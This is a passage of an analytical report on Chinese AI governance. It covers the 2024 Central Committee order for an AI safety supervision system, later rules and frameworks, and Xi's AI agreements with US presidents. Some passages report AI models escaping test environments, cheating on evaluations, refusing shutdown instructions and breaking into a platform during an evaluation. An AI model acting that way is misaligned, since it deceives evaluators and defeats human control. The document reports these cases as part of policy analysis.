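Expert advice could also have changed the leaders' minds. Neither lecture to the Politburo is public, but what is known about the lecturers gives this explanation little support. Zheng is known for work on computer vision and robotics. Gao, who lectured in 2018, wrote an essay on Xi's statements about AI for the *People's Daily* in February 2025, and the title of Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes opportunity and development. Advice about harm was also not new. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured the legislature's standing committee on AI's development and social impact. DigiChina published the text as *Read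 What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

Xi called AI a possible "international public good", a phrase Singer traces to a statement that scientists from China and the West issued in Venice in 2024. The link is possible, but Chinese leaders had for years described the Belt and Road programme as an international public good (国际公共产品), so Xi could have taken the phrase from earlier Chinese usage.

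Foreign audiences were only part of the reason China's leaders began using stronger language about AI risk. Some of that language appeared abroad first. The government asked for human control in its global initiative of October 2023, and Ding Xuexiang made the same demand at a domestic conference in April 2026. Li and Xi spoke of loss of control to international audiences in the summer of 2026, and the commerce ministry included it in its export proposals that October. But the Politburo used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" in April 2025, before it appeared in the diplomatic action plan that July. In 2018 foreign audiences made little difference. Xi raised much the same concerns in his letter to the Shanghai conference that September, which China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reports, as he did with the Politburo six weeks later.

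Rivalry with the United States explains the attention to risk less well than it explains other parts of the texts. It is the obvious reason why Xi wanted core technologies in China's own hands in 2018, months after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers, and why he dwelt on chips in 2025. A country that fears falling behind has reason to say less about danger. Xi did, however, treat rule-making as part of the competition when he told the Politburo to "firmly grasp the initiative of AI development and governance", so rivalry may help explain his paragraph on global rules. It doesn't explain a domestic system for emergencies, which gives China no advantage over a rival.

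Part of what looks like new alarm may be Xi pressing officials to finish work that was already due. The 2017 plan set 2025 as the date for having initial AI laws and the ability to control AI safety, and the Central Committee ordered the supervision system in July 2024. In April 2025, the year the laws were due, Xi told officials to "hasten" (加紧) making them. The timetable cannot explain why he used the word "unprecedented", however, since he could have pressed for the laws without it.

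Advances in AI capability probably started the change in 2023, and the timetable helped keep it going through 2025. The need to speak to other governments best explains the timing of the most serious language. These causes can all operate at once, and the public texts are not enough to separate their effects more precisely.

### The text to watch

In the domestic texts, emphasis on AI risk rose in steps between 2023 and April 2025, then levelled off or fell slightly in the plan texts and the 2026 Politburo meeting. Over the same period, the leaders' language to foreign audiences kept getting stronger. The domestic pause may only reflect which subjects came up, since the Politburo has not held another study session on AI and the last plenum had other business.

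Xi's report to the Party congress in the second half of 2027 should be the best test of how much weight the leadership gives AI risk, because it will be the highest-ranking text of its five-year period. In his 2017 report, Xi called for AI to be integrated with the real economy, and in 2022 he listed it among new engines of growth. He attached no risk to it in either report.

If the 2027 report calls for AI to remain under human control, or mentions loss of control in its national security chapter, the whole leadership will have committed to language from the speeches to foreign audiences. If it mentions only AI Plus and better governance, the domestic emphasis on AI risk will have levelled off in 2025. A third Politburo session on AI could provide an answer sooner, especially if Xi repeated there what he said in Shanghai about measures against loss of control.

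## The 2024 order to build an AI safety supervision system

In July 2024, between Xi's two Politburo sessions on AI, the Central Committee ordered officials to establish a supervision system for AI *anquan*. The order outranks anything Xi said at either session, but it is only twelve Chinese characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The committee did not define *anquan* or say which dangers the system should cover. Officials and editors who have since explained the order have emphasised different dangers.

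### Why one line counts as an instruction

Each Central Committee customarily uses its third plenum to set out economic reforms. The 1978 third plenum began Deng Xiaoping's opening of the economy, and the 2013 one promised the market a "decisive" role. The committee called both epoch-making in its *Decision of the CPC Central Committee on Further Comprehensively Deepening Reform*, adopted on July 18, 2024. (The official English version calls the document a "resolution".) According to Bit Wise, it contains 300 reform measures in 50 pages, so most get a line or two.

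The committee told the Party to complete all these tasks by 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic. In the order's closing paragraphs, it told officials to draw up lists of tasks, timetables and priorities, and to decide which body is responsible for each reform. The Party's inspection teams, whose findings can end careers, must check on progress. Xi rarely attaches a deadline or an inspection to the requests he makes in speeches.

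The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the Party judges its own compliance. In the 2024 decision, the committee declared the tasks set in 2013 broadly complete. It also left open what form the AI safety supervision system should take and who should build it. NPC Observer identified seven laws that the committee wanted enacted or amended, none about AI. Shen Chunyao, who heads the legislature's legal affairs office, said many other tasks would also need legislation, but that lawmakers could authorise trials first where experience was lacking.

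Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI reported in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that a senior legislative official had suggested applying existing rules flexibly and testing policies locally before passing a national AI law. Officials could therefore issue only regulations and technical standards and still claim to have met the deadline.

### Two clauses in two chapters

The committee mentioned AI four times in the decision. It listed AI among strategic industries and among fields for cooperation with Belt and Road countries. The other two mentions are about governing the technology.

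| | Generative AI | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| Official English | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Chapter | Tenth, on culture | Thirteenth, on national security |
| Paragraph | 40, on governing the internet | 51, on public safety |
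| Neighbouring subjects | Online content, news and public opinion, protection of minors | Disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

Just before the generative AI clause, the committee ordered officials to manage news propaganda and online opinion together. In that context, "managing" generative AI must largely mean controlling what chatbots say and what people use them to post. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the safety clause must therefore be about something else. It translates the clause more literally than the official translation does, as an order to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

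The choice of verbs supports him. In paragraph 51 the drafters asked officials to improve or strengthen the arrangements for disasters, workplaces, food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. They wrote "establish" (建立) only for AI. By July 2024 China already had rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, mostly about content. If the committee had wanted more of these, "improve" would have been the natural verb, as it was for generative AI. Xi had also reportedly told the drafters to leave out measures already under way, though NPC Observer notes that they did not always do so.

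Of the neighbouring paragraphs, 50 covers the national security apparatus and 52 covers policing, petitions and organised crime. If the drafters had mainly feared subversion or unrest, they could have put AI in one of these. An earlier chapter on the economy covers dependence on foreign technology.

### What kind of danger the placing implies

Sheehan infers that the committee meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. The position of the clause supports "public safety" more than "large-scale", because the same paragraph covers not only earthquakes but also contaminated food and factory accidents, which usually hurt a few people at a time.

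In paragraph 51, the committee also wanted officials to trace workplace accidents back to whoever was at fault, and to strengthen the system of responsibility for food and drugs. If officials modelled AI supervision on these fields, they would inspect systems before an accident, investigate afterwards and punish negligence. That approach would suit a hospital's diagnostic software or a self-driving bus.

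The committee ordered a stronger cybersecurity system and the new AI system in the same sentence, so AI *anquan* could also mean mostly protecting models and their data from hackers. But the drafters may have paired the two because the internet regulator handles much of both, rather than because they saw the dangers as similar. If they had seen AI as a branch of cybersecurity, they would not have needed a separate system for it.

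The mention of biosafety, which comes just before cybersecurity and can involve mass death, is some evidence that the committee meant catastrophic risk. But the drafters asked for "supervision, early warning, prevention and control" (监管预警防控) for biosafety and only supervision for AI.

China's leaders had probably heard warnings about advanced AI. Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in 2018. In a 2021 paper that Sheehan describes, Gao and his co-authors argued that a general AI able to improve itself could far surpass human intelligence, and that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. In 2023 Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, co-signed a warning of "large-scale loss of life" from unchecked progress. About a week later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the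 most advanced AI. On July 17, 2024, while the Central Committee was in session, Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people and escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

Given this history, the drafters may have had such dangers in mind and thought a general phrase would cover them, or they may have known the language of catastrophe and decided not to use it. Chinese experts disagreed about how urgent the dangers were. At the Shanghai conference that month, Gao called general AI a distant possibility, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao wanted researchers to shift effort to safety quickly.

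### What the "100 Questions" add

The fullest official explanation is in a study guide for Party members, partly translated in CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Question 97 covers why China needs to establish the system. The American translators rendered *anquan* as "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer.

The compilers gave three reasons, beginning with the speed of AI's progress. They described large models as a breakthrough in "general AI", but their list of risks, from jobs and privacy to international relations, repeated the State Council's 2017 list almost word for word. Officials wrote that list five years before ChatGPT, about a much weaker technology, so it is poor evidence of what worried the Central Committee in 2024.

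The second reason, high-quality development, is where the newer thinking appears. The compilers wanted China to learn from the "profound lessons" of countries that developed first and governed later, and to give up growth "at the expense of safety". They warned of safety risks that are hard to foresee (难以预料), and asked officials to look for loopholes or blind spots in each "disruptive innovation" and deal with them promptly. This goes well beyond filtering content and would cover loss of control, though the compilers did not mention that risk.

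Their third reason was that China should help lead the global governance of AI. They cited the British summit and Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. From the initiative they mentioned people-centred AI, equality and mutual benefit, but not its demand that AI always remain under human control. Because they had an obvious opportunity to include that demand, its omission counts against the view that the order was chiefly about losing control of AI.

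The guide is an authoritative explanation, though the Central Committee did not adopt it. CSIS attributes it to two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Ng says Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. She may have meant a companion volume, or staff may have written the materials under the leaders' names. Either way, officials are expected to learn the guide's account of the decision, which is not true of a minister's interview.

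It also shows signs of having several authors. The answer on AI describes AI *anquan* as an important part of Xi's national security doctrine, while another answer lists sixteen fields of national security that include the deep sea and the polar regions but not AI.

### Xi, the regulators and the Party press

Xi's own 21-page explanation of the decision has more personal authority than the guide. The passage on technology that Bit Wise quotes is about innovation and China's reliance on core technologies that others control. It gives a reason for self-reliance but does not help identify the dangers that AI supervisors should look for.

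Zhuang Rongwen, head of the internet regulator, discussed the plenum with Xinhua on August 12, 2024, three weeks after the decision came out. According to Concordia AI, he promised to hold a "bottom line" on AI *anquan* through standards for testing and emergency response. The misuse he wanted to prevent was leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. Zhuang combined the tools of public safety with the harms his agency already policed. He can speak for his agency's plans but not for the Central Committee, and he was discussing internet governance, where a minister would naturally bring up fake information.

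The best evidence of concern about the most advanced systems is an opinion article in the *People's Daily*. Sheehan reports that its author stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of general-purpose models. The article shows which ideas the Party's editors found acceptable at the time, but it does not establish what the committee had decided.

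China Media Project interpreted the order using a voluntary safety framework that a standards committee published that September. The framework has a long list of risks, with AI competing with humans for control at the end. The standards committee ranks far below the Central Committee, so its framework is weak evidence of what the order meant.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the government referred to AI safety in high-level plans on public safety and emergencies, the same context in which the clause appears in paragraph 51. The five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2026 calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The Central Committee had left those three measures out of its recommendations five months earlier.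 The full plan therefore kept more of Xi's April 2025 language than the recommendations or the plan's chapter titles suggest.

### Which reading holds up

| Reading | Wording and place of the clause | "100 Questions" | Regulators and the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of content | Against: generative AI has its own clause, on internet governance | Not mentioned | Zhuang names fake information |
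| Public safety and accidents | For: the paragraph is about public safety | Partly for: unforeseen risks, but also jobs and privacy | For: emergency response in Zhuang's interview and later plans |
| Cybersecurity | Some support: same sentence | Little support | Zhuang names data leaks |
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Possible, but not named | Possible, but not named | For: the *People's Daily* article |

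The decision's text best supports the reading that the committee wanted to supervise AI as a public hazard, closely related to cybersecurity. The view that it meant catastrophic risk is based on commentary, mostly the least authoritative commentary. The view that it meant content control is based on Zhuang's interview and earlier regulation, but its supporters need to explain why the committee wrote two clauses when one would have been enough.

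These readings can overlap in practice. Chinese agencies tend to carry out broad orders through work they already do, and the internet regulator could easily make fake news and data leaks the core of the new system. Officials would then carry out a public safety order mainly by policing content, whatever the drafters intended.

*Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives supervision another purpose, describing it as a first step toward removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. Both economists work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and their article has no official force. But the guide also presents supervision as a requirement of high-quality development, so officials who want light rules can cite an official text too.

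### The document that would settle it

A law or State Council regulation issued expressly to carry out the order could settle what *anquan* means in it, if it defined the risks, specified the systems covered and named the supervising body. If it required developers to show before release that people can stop a system, the order would cover loss of control. Duties to report accidents and preserve evidence for investigators would follow the model of industrial safety. If developers' main duties were to filter answers and label images, *anquan* would in practice mean content control.

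The choice of supervisor would also be informative, because the emergency management ministry handles accidents and disasters, while the internet regulator's experience is in content and data.

The Central Committee could also leave the term undefined and declare the task complete in 2029. The rules it then cited as proof would show what it was willing to accept as AI safety.

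## What has been built since 2024: laws, rules and institutions

By November 2026, Chinese officials had carried out some of the leadership's demands on AI safety and had barely started on others. They had issued binding rules on AI labels, companion chatbots and the content of public AI services, and a national law had gained an article on AI, but China still had no general AI law. On the most serious dangers, such as AI helping with weapons or escaping control, companies had mostly received advice, although regulators were drafting a standard that could change this.

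### Demands and results

How far a Chinese text binds a company depends on who issued it and in what form. Laws passed by the legislature and regulations issued by the State Council can impose heavy fines or require a licence. Companies must also obey ministry rules, usually called "measures" or "provisions", but these can set only modest fines and cannot create licence requirements. Opinions, plans and frameworks cannot create penalties. Recommended technical standards are voluntary, but companies may not sell products that break mandatory ones.

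The table compares what officials have produced with the five measures Xi asked for in April 2025. Together, those measures would make up most of the supervision system that the Central Committee ordered in July 2024.

| Demand | What exists | Legal force | Who enforces it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | An AI article in the Cybersecurity Law; ministry rules on algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, labels and human-like services | Binding, but the AI article gives companies no duties | The internet regulator, with the police and other ministries | A general AI law; rules on dangerous abilities |
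| Monitoring | Registration of algorithms and public chatbots | Binding | The internet regulator | A national platform that tracks what models can do |
| Early warning | A duty to report security flaws in software | Binding | The industry ministry | A level of ability that triggers a warning |
| Emergency response | The national emergency plan; a duty to report cyber incidents | The plan binds officials; the duty binds network operators | Central and local governments; the internet regulator | A duty to report a dangerous model before it harms a network |
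| Ethics rules | Review committees at institutions that do sensitive research | Binding | The science ministry and the ministry for each field | Reviewers who are independent of the developer |

### The Cybersecurity Law and the rules below it

In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 1, 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. In July 2026 Xinhua presented this as bringing AI into the country's legal system for cybersecurity. But the article places duties on the state, so no company can violate it. In practice, it lets ministries cite a national law when they write rules on AI safety. The same amendment raised the top fine for the worst cybersecurity failures to 10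 million yuan, which could also apply to an AI company that leaves its network unprotected.

The labelling rules show how officials turn recommendations into binding requirements. The internet regulator had already required watermarks on AI-made video in November 2022, but China Media Project found that some companies removed them for paying customers and that the authorities seemed to tolerate this. A standards committee under the regulator called for clearer requirements in September 2024, in the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Four agencies issued them in March 2025, along with a mandatory standard, and they took effect that September. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's data, and platforms must check for the hidden one. The labels help viewers recognise fakes but don't limit what a model can do.

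The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a companion or relative. In its December 2025 draft, the internet regulator proposed that providers remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. It also proposed that larger services pass a security assessment. Regulators had moved beyond forbidden content to address the harm a chatbot's manner can do to its user.

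The courts have filled some gaps with older law. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, which Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes* summarises. Unless a law sets a stricter test, a victim must show that somebody was at fault. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what its makers did to prevent harm, and whether the user could have foreseen the harm. A laboratory that ignored official safety advice could therefore find it harder to defend itself, even though there is no penalty for ignoring the advice. But compensation comes only after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people.

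### Monitoring, warning and emergencies

Officials already know a good deal about the AI industry. The 2023 chatbot rules require registrations and security assessments, from which the regulator learns which public services exist and how they answer forbidden questions. Since 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. But a model's ability to plan a cyberattack or mislead its testers is not this kind of flaw, and a developer that discovers it has no clear duty to tell anyone.

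In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to establish a supervision platform for AI safety, watch for risks from new technology and publish regular guidance on avoiding them, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*. Li Shenglong, who teaches at the Central Party School for senior officials, had asked for the same things in very similar words in 2025, in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*. Both may have been using stock phrases, but the minister's request suggests that China did not yet have a platform that worked well.

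Chen's six risks were political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption to how society is governed, and the transformation of war. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attacks were becoming automatic. He did not list loss of human control over AI, which suggests that the security ministry worries less about that than about hostile actors using AI.

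The main text on emergencies is the national plan that the Central Committee and the State Council revised in February 2025. It names AI incidents among those that officials must prepare for, and it obliges governments at every level to organise a response. But the plan is general, covering everything from floods to epidemics, and does not specify what would make an AI incident serious or who could order a company to switch off a model.

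Since November 2025, separate measures have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. Operators that hide an incident face penalties. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese platform, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform would have to report the intrusion. An escape attempt that the laboratory stopped in time might not count as a reportable incident, although the authorities could learn as much from it.

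### Ethics committees

Ethics review committees are the closest thing China now has to a check on research before it produces a product. In August 2025, the industry ministry published draft measures specific to AI.

Reviewers examine a plan at the start of a project, when the laboratory may not know what its model will be able to do, because abilities often appear only during training. A committee that approves a harmless proposal would have to review the project again when the results come in, and it would need people who can test models as well as review written proposals.

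### Three editions of a safety framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, published the first version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework on September 9, 2024. TC260 said it wrote this version to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework came out seven weeks after the Central Committee's order for a supervision system, but TC260 did not present it as that system.

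The first edition's list of risks ended with AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second edition followed on September 15, 2025. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that research organisations and leading companies helped to write it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in it growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. They also noted the Party's steady attention to online content.

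TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition, came out on September 14, 2026. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive" self-improvement, and that people need to be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will go beyond human prediction and control. The preface also presents the document as a search for answers to the four questions Xi asked in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists his phrase about strengthening risk awareness among the guiding principles. Xi's language to foreign governments therefore took two months to reach a text for Chinese developers, though the text has low rank.

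Even the AI Safety Governance Framework puts development first. It calls innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention its starting point and goal.

The new edition is more practical than the earlier ones, with five grades of risk and a long appendix on AI agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, compares the appendix to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person has to approve risky actions, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. According to OhmyNews, the edition also discusses real models that cheated on evaluations or refused an instruction to shut down. The edition counts foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, which would puzzle most safety researchers abroad, since a shortage of chips does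 not make a model behave unpredictably.

Colville, at China Media Project, called the first framework "more a roadmap" or even a wish list than a law. That is fair, but several items on the list have since become rules. TC260 turns such lists into national standards, ministries refer to the standards, and companies then need to meet them to launch a product. The labelling rules went through this process in a year. It is not yet clear whether the passages on loss of control will also become rules.

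### Agents: the first binding rule on control?

In May 2026 the internet regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

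This goes further than the framework, since three powerful agencies have now asked companies for specific abilities. But companies cannot be fined under a policy document, and "improve" sets no level that they have to reach. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could set such a level and carry fines. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

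Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, said on September 1 that China needed to be especially alert to advanced models that get past their test environments and attack real systems. Researchers had reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, so the concern was no longer limited to American models.

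The British test is the clearest recent case of a public body examining a Chinese model for dangerous abilities instead of forbidden content. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, also published tests of leading models for deception, self-copying, and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". These tests were research, and a worse result would not have stopped a company from releasing a model.

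The enforcement cases that regulators publicise, by contrast, concern content and registration. In June 2025 the internet regulator reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs, unregistered chatbots and missing labels. Officials may act on more serious matters in private, for example through the security ministry, but a company that hears only about the public cases will assign its lawyers and testers to content and registration.

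### A safety association without powers

China has no direct counterpart to the British institute. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety.

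The association gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to, and its members include some of China's best specialists. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, publish a result or delay a launch. Some members also build models or advise ministries that promote the industry, which makes them well informed but less independent. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the industry ministry's academy, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult.

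### The general AI law, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT caught the world's attention, the State Council put a draft AI Law on its list of bills to send to the legislature. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a model law proposing a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky products that would need a permit. The State Council listed the bill again in its 2024 plan.

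In 2025 the State Council dropped the bill from its plan and promised instead to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan used similar language about projects still in research and drafting. These commitments were weaker than a promise to submit a bill, and many observers concluded that the government had shelved the law.

Official language on an AI law grew firmer again in 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up research on AI legislation. On July 31, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said the commission would speed up work on the AI Law itself, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang listed this under the last of three tasks, alongside support for new AI businesses. On November 3, his colleague Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, but China still had no such law, according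 to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Wang gave some idea of what the law will probably be like. He spoke of safety standards and ethical rules covering AI systems from development to use, and of separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, adds that companies would get transition periods and trial schemes that tolerate mistakes, while developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The Korean broadcaster SBS relays Bloomberg's view, in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026), that Beijing is seeking a balance because it recognises that AI could escape control or be used for cyberattacks. That is plausible, but the NDRC's job is to plan growth, so a law it shapes will probably be gentle on the industry.

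The legislature can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. On November 6, three days after Wang spoke, its standing committee ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which governments had founded only in July. It also adopted an anti-corruption law at that meeting, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). NPC Observer reports that this law was among the bills the Central Committee had named in its 2024 decision. No ministry, however, has to deliver an AI law by 2029.

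### Delay or haste

The main argument for delaying a general AI law is that it would fix definitions that the technology may soon make outdated. If lawmakers had passed a bill in 2023, they would have written it around chatbots and would now be amending it to cover agents. Chinese regulators prefer "small incisions" (小切口), narrow rules on one problem at a time, which they can revise in months. Ministries also gain experience this way, and companies that compete with American laboratories avoid a broad new burden.

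The argument for moving quickly starts with the resulting patchwork of rules. Li Shenglong criticizes outdated laws and control that is split among ministries, local governments and companies, and wants a law that settles who is liable when an algorithm causes harm. He also warns that technology could get out of control and turn against humanity. Narrow rules deal poorly with dangers that aren't tied to a particular product. For example, a model that can help with a cyberattack may fall under neither the rule on companion chatbots nor the rule on labeling pictures and text.

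I think the strongest reason for wanting something that ranks above a ministry's rule is legal. If Beijing wanted to require a licence for the most powerful models, a ministry could not impose one alone, but the State Council could do so by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. The lack of an AI Law is therefore a weaker explanation for the absence of such licensing than it seems.

### Where the rules bind

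| Danger | What developers must do now | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Filter, assess and register before a public launch | Binding |
| Deception through fakes | Label what the system produces | Binding |
| Harm to users of companion chatbots | Protect vulnerable users | Binding |
| Misuse of personal data | Follow the data protection laws | Binding, with heavy fines |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Improve detection, blocking and recovery | Policy; mandatory standard in preparation |
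| Cyberattacks that use AI | Secure their own networks and report incidents | Binding for networks, advice for models |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Follow the safety framework | Advice |
| Loss of control over advanced models | Follow the safety framework | Advice |

The rules are strictest where harm is already common or touches the Party's authority. Criminal law covers someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, but it does not require the model's developer to run the test that might have prevented the crime. In February 2024, TC260 mentioned this danger in its technical requirements for chatbots, along with models that deceive people or copy themselves. It asked providers to pay attention to these risks but set no metrics for them.

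The export proposals of October 2026 are a partial exception, since they cover powerful models but not their use inside China.

### What would show real concern

China's leaders care a great deal about political content, and they control it through ministry rules without any general law. In 2023 regulators finalized rules on chatbots three months after the draft. The slow progress of the AI Law is therefore weak evidence that the leaders are unconcerned about AI's dangers.

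The legislature's pace does not excuse the lack of a rule on dangerous abilities, because seven agencies could have issued one the same way they did for chatbots. They may have judged that Chinese models were not yet capable enough to need it, which was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to maintain after the Kimi K3 test. They may also have lacked reliable tests, or feared slowing companies that were catching up with American rivals. Their published texts do not show which reason mattered most.

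A mandatory test before release would be the best evidence of a change. China already requires a security assessment before a chatbot launches to the public, so officials know how to run such a test. They would have to add questions on weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of shutdown, and specify which results would block a launch. The agent standard could do this if it requires developers to prove that an operator can stop the system. It would also need to cover models that companies use or test internally, because the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

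A duty to report dangerous behaviour, with penalties for failing to do so, would be less burdensome and might come sooner. Wang Ruomeng's remarks in November point towards such a duty, and the cyber incident measures, which set deadlines, could serve as a model. Without penalties, companies have a strong incentive to hide embarrassing near-misses, especially if a competitor or a foreign government might use the information.

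Both duties would require someone who can check the answers. The internet regulator draws on outside institutes for technical advice. Giving a regulator its own engineers, enough computing power to test the largest models, and the right to enter a laboratory would be a much larger commitment than issuing another edition of the framework. It would also require money and skilled people every year, which makes it harder to announce for show.

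## What Xi has agreed with US presidents

Chinese regulators can only make rules for companies within their reach, but an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in either China or the United States could do damage in the other country. Xi has discussed the risks of AI with Joe Biden and Donald Trump since November 2023, and has agreed with them to hold government talks, to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to open a channel for AI incidents. None of this is in a treaty, and the summaries each government publishes often differ.

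### Biden: California, Geneva and Lima

Xi met Biden near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, four weeks after announcing his Global AI Governance Initiative. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. According to the White House, both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese foreign ministry listed government talks on AI among several areas of cooperation, alongside drug control and military contacts, without specifying what they would cover.

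American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. His delegation had officials from most of the bodies that write China's AI rules, including the science and industry ministries, the NDRC and the internet regulator.

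The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable, so the talks could not resolve the main Chinese complaint. The two sides issued no joint statement.

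In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round of talks with Chinese officials in Beijing, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government gave a reason. The American election probably took up much of the time, and neither side had gained enough from the first round to make a second urgent.

Xi and Biden agreed on more at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and for prudence in developing military AI. China had resisted similar language before. That May, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge on nuclear weapons, and in September China declined to join some 60 governments in endorsing guidelines on military AI at a summit in Seoul.

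The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that advise whoever decides. If an AI program mistook a satellite's signal for a missile attack, a president might have minutes to respond to the false alarm, and the pledge would still be kept because a human made the decision. The pledge also committed the two countries to little, since neither was likely to let software launch its missiles. But it is the most specific limit on AI that Xi has accepted with an American president, and the only one on a military use that appears in both governments' accounts.

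### Trump: from Busan to Washington

Xi told Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that AI was one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the best-documented results were commercial, including a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts and a pledge to buy Boeing aircraft. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, writes that the May and September summits together produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, but both specific undertakings date from September.

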